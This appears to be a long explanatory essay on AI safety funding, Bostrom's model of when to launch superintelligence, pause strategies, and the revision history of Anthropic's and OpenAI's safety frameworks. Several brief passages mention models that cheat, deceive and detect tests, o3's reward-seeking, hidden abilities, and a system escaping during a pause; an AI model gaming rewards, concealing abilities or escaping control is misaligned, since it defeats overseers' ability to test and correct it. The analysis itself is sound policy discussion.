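Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In the 2025 slides, Jones said that spending about $100 billion, a third of that amount, was straightforward to justify.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 organisations that make grants for AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds. The bulletin's numbers are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Even uncorrected, the 2026 total is about 0.006% of US GDP.

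Large pledges can take a long time to become grants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include making society more resilient to AI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026. The foundation said in June that it was finalising grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and few figures for that spending are public. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week of compute at one company is too little data to estimate what all AI companies spend. But even if companies and governments together spent ten times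 as much as the grant-makers, the total would be only about $20 billion.

Companies have little reason to close the gap themselves, because a developer that spends more on safety pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

Researchers could not use $310 billion next year. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with up to $200 million or more for those ready to expand, which suggests that there are few good places to put the money. Jones calculates the value of reducing the risk, not how much money today's researchers could use. How quickly to raise spending, and what to spend it on, depend on when the danger comes.

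### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared working on a distant threat to being nearsighted. A researcher who starts decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

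Other work gains from an early start. Finding out sooner that a field is heading the wrong way prevents more wasted work. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer, and an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord judged that such efforts could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also suggested, with less certainty, that some research has to proceed in stages that each depend on the last, so hiring more people later may not make up for a late start. He recommended spending the next decade building up people, money and knowledge of which problems matter, and leaving most of the specialist research for afterwards.

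Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt asked what follows if the timing is uncertain. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives early, while many others will be able to work on one that arrives late. Since the early case will receive less work in total, an extra year of work on it should achieve more.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using the median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. They also judged present work to be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case, and expected the late case to receive ten times as much work in total. By these guesses, work on the early case was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3).

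His second model assumes that work mainly attracts more work, so the field grows exponentially until the danger arrives. The value of a contribution then depends on how much it enlarges the existing field. The colleagues thought past work on the late case was three times as large as past work on the early case, so a given effort added proportionally more to the early case. This gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and warned that replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could reverse the answer.

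### If superintelligence is a few years away

The chance of an early arrival now looks much higher. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. That makes arrival by 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, nearly as likely as not. If the two cases are equally likely and the other guesses stay the same, work on the early case is 15 times as valuable as work on the other case in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. The other guesses are dated too, and the advantage would shrink if most of the work since 2015 has already gone to the early case.

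Ord's original reasons also have different weights when the period is short. He thought that recruitment could enlarge a movement by a double-digit percentage each year. At 15% a year, one unit of effort becomes about 66 in 30 years, but only 1.5 in three. A new doctoral student may not finish in time to help. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can experiment on models that cheat, deceive and detect tests, but it still applies because superintelligence may work differently from those models. Course setting is still valuable because a year spent on a mistaken approach would use up much of the available time.

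AI agents are becoming the kind of later tool that Ord had in mind and could make research far cheaper, which is one reason to hold some money back. But that help may arrive at the same time as the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. In the model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later step. In one scenario, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the period. The chance of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by committing a fixed share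 of compute to safety before knowing which methods will work, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable.

If superintelligence is likely within a few years, most of any new money should go to direct research and to the kinds of training and organisation that produce results quickly. That does not justify abandoning slower projects, because Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, and founding a research field or training students could be very valuable in the longer part of it. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be giving too much weight to that possibility.

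In Jones's model, spending more only partly makes up for having less time. When the danger is five years away, people spend 16.9% of GDP a year and still face a 0.78% risk, while with 20 years they spend 10.2% a year and reduce the risk to 0.62%. The gap would probably be wider if research has to proceed in stages, which the model ignores. Jones's model also leaves out what people would lose by waiting for advanced AI, a loss that Nick Bostrom weighs against the gain in safety in his model of delay.

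## Nick Bostrom's model of when delay is worth its cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about existential risk, including in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, surprised many people who knew his earlier work. In it, he asks how long the people alive today should wait for safer AI, given that many of them will die while they wait.

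Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, but the disease could kill the patient first. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that refusing to play does not make anyone safe, since about 170,000 people die every day.

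The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk mostly took the impersonal view, and in 2003 he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered that risk. He has left the impersonal analysis of AI timing for later. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not call the person-affecting view correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible ethics.

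### Launching now or never

Suppose that people can either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, L₁ the average number of years people have left if it goes well, and L₀ the number they have left without it. Launching gives the longer expected life if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which is the same as p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L₁ he assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, and a person who always faced that rate would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Bostrom's break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. It would rise to 98.6% if life after superintelligence were also twice as good, and fall to 33%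 if superintelligence added only 20 years and made life no better.

Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", and that it would be highly misleading to describe a 97% risk as acceptable. He wanted only to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk were very high. The 97% figure also assumes there is no third option, such as waiting for the risk to fall, as a patient might put off an operation with a 97% death rate if the odds were likely to improve.

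### Waiting for the risk to fall

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the date. Before the launch they die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, and after a successful one at a rate m₁ of 0.07%. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research proceeds. If the launch happens after t years, people can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

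The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the length of life that follows. E(t) is greatest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if that is zero or less, people should launch immediately. Rearranging the formula shows that they should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Beyond that point, another year of waiting costs more in ordinary deaths than it saves by making the launch safer. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the right moment comes at a risk of about 19%. If it cuts the risk by half each year, the right moment comes at about 3%.

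These are some of Bostrom's results for the best delay:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
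| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A LessWrong commenter noticed the misprint, and the formula gives 31.4.)

In Bostrom's model, long delays make sense only when the risk is high and alignment research is slow but not useless. Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if research is fast, and it is pointless if research achieves nothing. The model therefore implies that a person who thinks the research is making no progress should launch at once, even at a 95% risk. This odd conclusion follows because superintelligence is the only thing in the model that can save people from dying of old age.

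The speed of research also matters more than the choice of date. With a risk of 50% today, the best date gives a person a life expectancy of 700 years if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, about 910 years if by 10%, and about 1,230 if by half. Charles Jones's case for spending much more on safety therefore fits well with Bostrom's model, although Bostrom worries more about delay.

### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

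Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value, but the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. The break-even risk in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it falls from 97% to about 44%, so the original figure looks sensitive to even a modest discount rate.

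Bostrom then supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today, which makes people more eager to reach it. Even an enormous improvement would not always justify launching immediately, because people would still want to raise their chance of living to enjoy it.

Bostrom's last adjustment uses a standard formula from economics to make each additional year of life worth less than the one before. This accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The table adds these changes one at a time, assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

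| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also make later life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also make each extra year worth less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays change by only a few years from row to row, but the risk remaining at launch is alarming. With all the adjustments in place, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. If research halves the risk each year, that chance is about 4%.

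### Priority to the worst off

The number of years people have left varies widely around the average of 40. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the basic formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch once the risk is down to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is down to 13%. If the risk is 50% today, the first person would wait about four months and the second nearly 13 years.

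Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that people who are badly off should get extra weight. He concludes that this favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people cannot wait long and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. He does not calculate how much earlier.

Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. On this view, young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

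### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built it but before they release it widely, researchers could test the real system in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, a burst of progress followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

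In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the next twelve months, and returns to 5% before eventually dropping to 2%. The best pause after superintelligence arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

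Under these assumptions, 1.3 years of work on the finished system removes nearly half the risk, while the five years before that remove less than a quarter. If people could also choose how quickly to build superintelligence, and the risk today were 50%, the best plan by Bostrom's calculation would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but five years sooner.

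The windfall is an assumption, and nobody has measured these rates. The o3 study gives the assumption some support, since the model's reward-seeking became obvious only in later snapshots. But a finished system that can detect when researchers are testing it could be harder to study than earlier versions. Catastrophe in Bostrom's model can happen only at launch, whereas a real system might escape during the pause, or someone might steal it. Bostrom considers whether the world might become more dangerous once such systems exist. If ordinary death rates doubled during the pause, the best pause in a scenario with a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

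Bostrom also drops the assumption that people know how large the risk is. Instead, they begin with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. He warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

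The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case for late pauses in *Against SURA* (2026). If a worldwide pause proves impossible, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to stop just before their rivals catch up, so that they can do alignment research with AI that is close to superintelligence. He calls this dangerous but cannot think of much better in that situation. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that one company could sensibly stop training earlier, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else followed. *AI pause the case for ASAP* warns against waiting at all, because developers could not stop instantly when the danger became clear.

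### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom does not think his calculations justify any particular policy, because no one controls the date and a badly run pause could be worse than none. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when it matters. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while large-scale training stops, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, and society would have no time to adapt to the stages in between.

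Much depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a leading developer pausing until its lead runs out, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. However, he estimates that today's leads are a few months long, which would cover only the shorter pauses in his model.

A government could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom thinks it might exempt the military and so move AI development into secret programmes with less competent safety work. He also thinks a pause that grew out of public hostility to AI would be more likely to last too long. An international ban with good verification could cover military programmes too, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. A ban with poor verification would reward countries that cheat. He sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a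 fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

### What future generations would change

Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations, whom he and many others care about. Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for his decision to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

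A LessWrong commenter tested how much the omission matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who consider only themselves would wait eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008, and the chance of extinction would fall from about 19% to about 6%. In this example, a fairly small concern for future people delays the best date by just over ten years.

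A fully impersonal calculation, which counts only whether humanity survives, would replace the death rate in Bostrom's formula with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, a successful launch would remove it, and research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept larger ones.

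Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the fraction of humanity that superintelligence kills. The simplest model then scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness and much else, and that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology advance.

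He also argued that the person-affecting view is closer to real politics than its rival, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics agreed that people care less about future generations, but denied that people are indifferent to extinction. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality.

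### How much life is there to gain?

Raising the 1,400 years to a million would barely change the best date in the basic model, but lowering it has more effect. If people could expect to live 60 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, and research cut a 20% risk by 10% a year, the best delay would be nearly 11 years instead of eight months. So the case for hurrying depends on a very large gain in lifespan, though its exact size matters little.

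The gain would also have to reach most people. If only one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years left, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer. Some LessWrong commenters feared worse outcomes, such as a few powerful people controlling superintelligence and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model does not include that danger because it treats death as the worst outcome.

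Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and people could then wait longer. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years' time, since most of them would live to see it. He also models a case in which the system exists but has not been released, and death rates suddenly fall to the level he expects after superintelligence. In a scenario with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%.

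One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of a breakthrough in longevity medicine, although he admits that one could change the answer considerably. The criticism is fair because his main tables assume that death rates stay the same until the launch. Bostrom replied that progress in the field has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

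### Who agrees to the operation

Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In his 2025 paper on the ethics of AI risk, he accepted that the medical rule of informed consent does not transfer easily to large engineering projects, because giving every person a veto would stop nearly all such projects. He called instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

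Bostrom told LessWrong readers that a cost-benefit analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but his results show why it matters who decides. Everyone would have to accept the same launch date for advanced AI, and people with ten years left to live have good reasons to want a different date from people with 60.

Their values differ too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction to get advanced AI. Häggström expects that most people would laugh at accepting a substantial risk of death in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would take that risk.

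### Would development start again after a pause?

In Bostrom's model, a pause that never ended would lose the most years of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives an expected 700 years of life, and launching after a five-year pause gives about 875. But the pause could become permanent, leaving people with their ordinary 40 years, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 21%.

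Bostrom describes one way a delay could keep being extended. When the planned date arrives, the people in charge may be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. After those decades, a new group with the same reasons may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries about cases where a single company or international body controls the timing.

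*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing as precedents. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift either ban. The 1970s rules on recombinant DNA are a counterexample, because officials relaxed them within a few years. Advanced AI would probably have far more customers than human cloning, so governments would face stronger pressure to let work resume.

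Investors might cause a long delay even if governments did not. On 30 November 2026, wolajacy argued in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long collapse in investment in the field. In wolajacy's view, AI progress comes only from growing investment and steadily improving computer chips. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be hard to revive, and better chips alone would bring much slower progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

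Katja Grace (2026) had dismissed this kind of fear earlier that month in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She compares refusing to stop for this reason to being on fire and refusing help for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about a technology that could do them so much good.

The prediction of a winter also conflicts with the fear that AI would leap ahead when a pause ended. A leap would require better chips and algorithms, and the more these improved, the less money developers would need to catch up. A slump in investment could therefore delay superintelligence by years without preventing it. On a person-affecting view, even a delay would do serious harm, since about 39% of the people alive today would die during a 20-year winter at the death rate Bostrom uses. On an impersonal view,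 a safer launch would be well worth a 20-year wait, provided researchers kept making progress while money was scarce.

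## Company safety frameworks that promise to stop if safeguards are missing

Bostrom would prefer a leading developer to pause on its own, but that developer would still have to decide when to stop while customers, investors and rivals gave it reasons to continue. Since 2023, several AI companies have tried to make that decision in advance through if-then commitments, promising to stop if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguard is ready. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the policy's history is the best evidence of how well these promises last.

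### A promise about safeguards that do not exist yet

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. A developer would state which capabilities it could handle with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. METR hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since the two groups could agree on the conditions for stopping without agreeing on when the danger would come.

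Holden Karnofsky, who then worked for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and has since joined Anthropic, made a similar case a month later in *We're Not Ready*. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the idea as a rule that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs more time to provide them. A company can make this promise before the protections exist, provided they are ready before the capability that requires them. This is attractive when nobody has a tested solution, because work can continue in the meantime.

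### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. A model crossed one of the thresholds between level 2 and level 3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Anthropic tested its more capable models against this threshold. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or apply level 3 protections. These guard against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model.

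Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the required protections were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, and it would not train anything equally or more capable until its security met the standard. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without similar protections, since it would then be adding little to the danger.

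### The stricter protections of May 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic was still building its level 3 protections. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) described four planned layers of defence against misuse: different levels of access for different customers, filters that check questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring for threats that the filters miss, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around them.

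Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards, a model due for release within days could help people create biological weapons.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, with the level 3 protections switched on. In one of Anthropic's tests, people without expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small and the test measured plans on paper, so it could not establish how many more people would succeed in making a weapon. Anthropic said it applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold.

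The commitment worked roughly as METR and Karnofsky had intended. Anthropic had the safeguard ready when it needed it, and it treated an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security requirement, so that level 3 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

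### Eight revisions

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind |
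| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise, but replaced prespecified tests with a broader case that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and ended the general promise to stop |
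| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that it could still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Some early changes followed small failures to comply. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Some tests were also not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed to be more flexible. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed margin because its methods could not measure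 one reliably.

### What became of the promise to stop

In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic ended that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models.

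Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding, but the company writes in its current policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes goals for its safety work and grades itself on them, and it issues a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it decides to take a risk largely because rivals pose the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

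It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models capable enough to cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

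Neither situation is likely at present. Clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). One careless competitor would rule out the other situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies.

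### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

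Several critics regretted the change but welcomed Anthropic's honesty about it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard limits and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable, but that breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also prefers candour to promises that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

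Others felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the new version, concedes that people could easily have thought the old policy bound Anthropic to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was bound to stop.

Competition is a good reason to make a promise depend on what rivals do, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to rewrite its policy, because a footnote in the old version already allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without protection. Anthropic previously had to stop unless such a rival appeared, and now has to stop only if it can show that rivals are far behind or equally careful.

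### Noticing the capability in time

An if-then commitment also fails if nobody notices that its condition has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test case because it is an early warning of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of progress.

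In Anthropic's example of a doubling in pace, a developer normally triples its compute over some period and also triples what it gets from each unit of compute, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain over the same period would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026, the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown that had other causes.

By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and its judgements were more subjective than it wanted. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a non-profit that had seen a confidential version of the analysis, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in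 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

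Anthropic changed its position within weeks. In a prospectus for investors on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than observations of current ones.

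Acting on a forecast is sensible here because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already over. But crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, closer tests of its models' alignment, and detailed records of all critical AI development. Other AI systems search these records for signs of trouble. Anthropic must send reports on this work to an outside reviewer.

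Biological knowledge is easier to test than a model's intentions. In the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly in their abilities and tendencies with scale. In any of these cases, a company that had promised to stop could fail to detect the danger that was meant to make it stop.

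### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to create new ones. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

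OpenAI can loosen its requirements if a rival releases high-risk AI, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company generally does not specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works.

The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. The company paused some work, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), while it began rewriting the framework. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had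 reached that level. Given the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI later released it with stronger safeguards.

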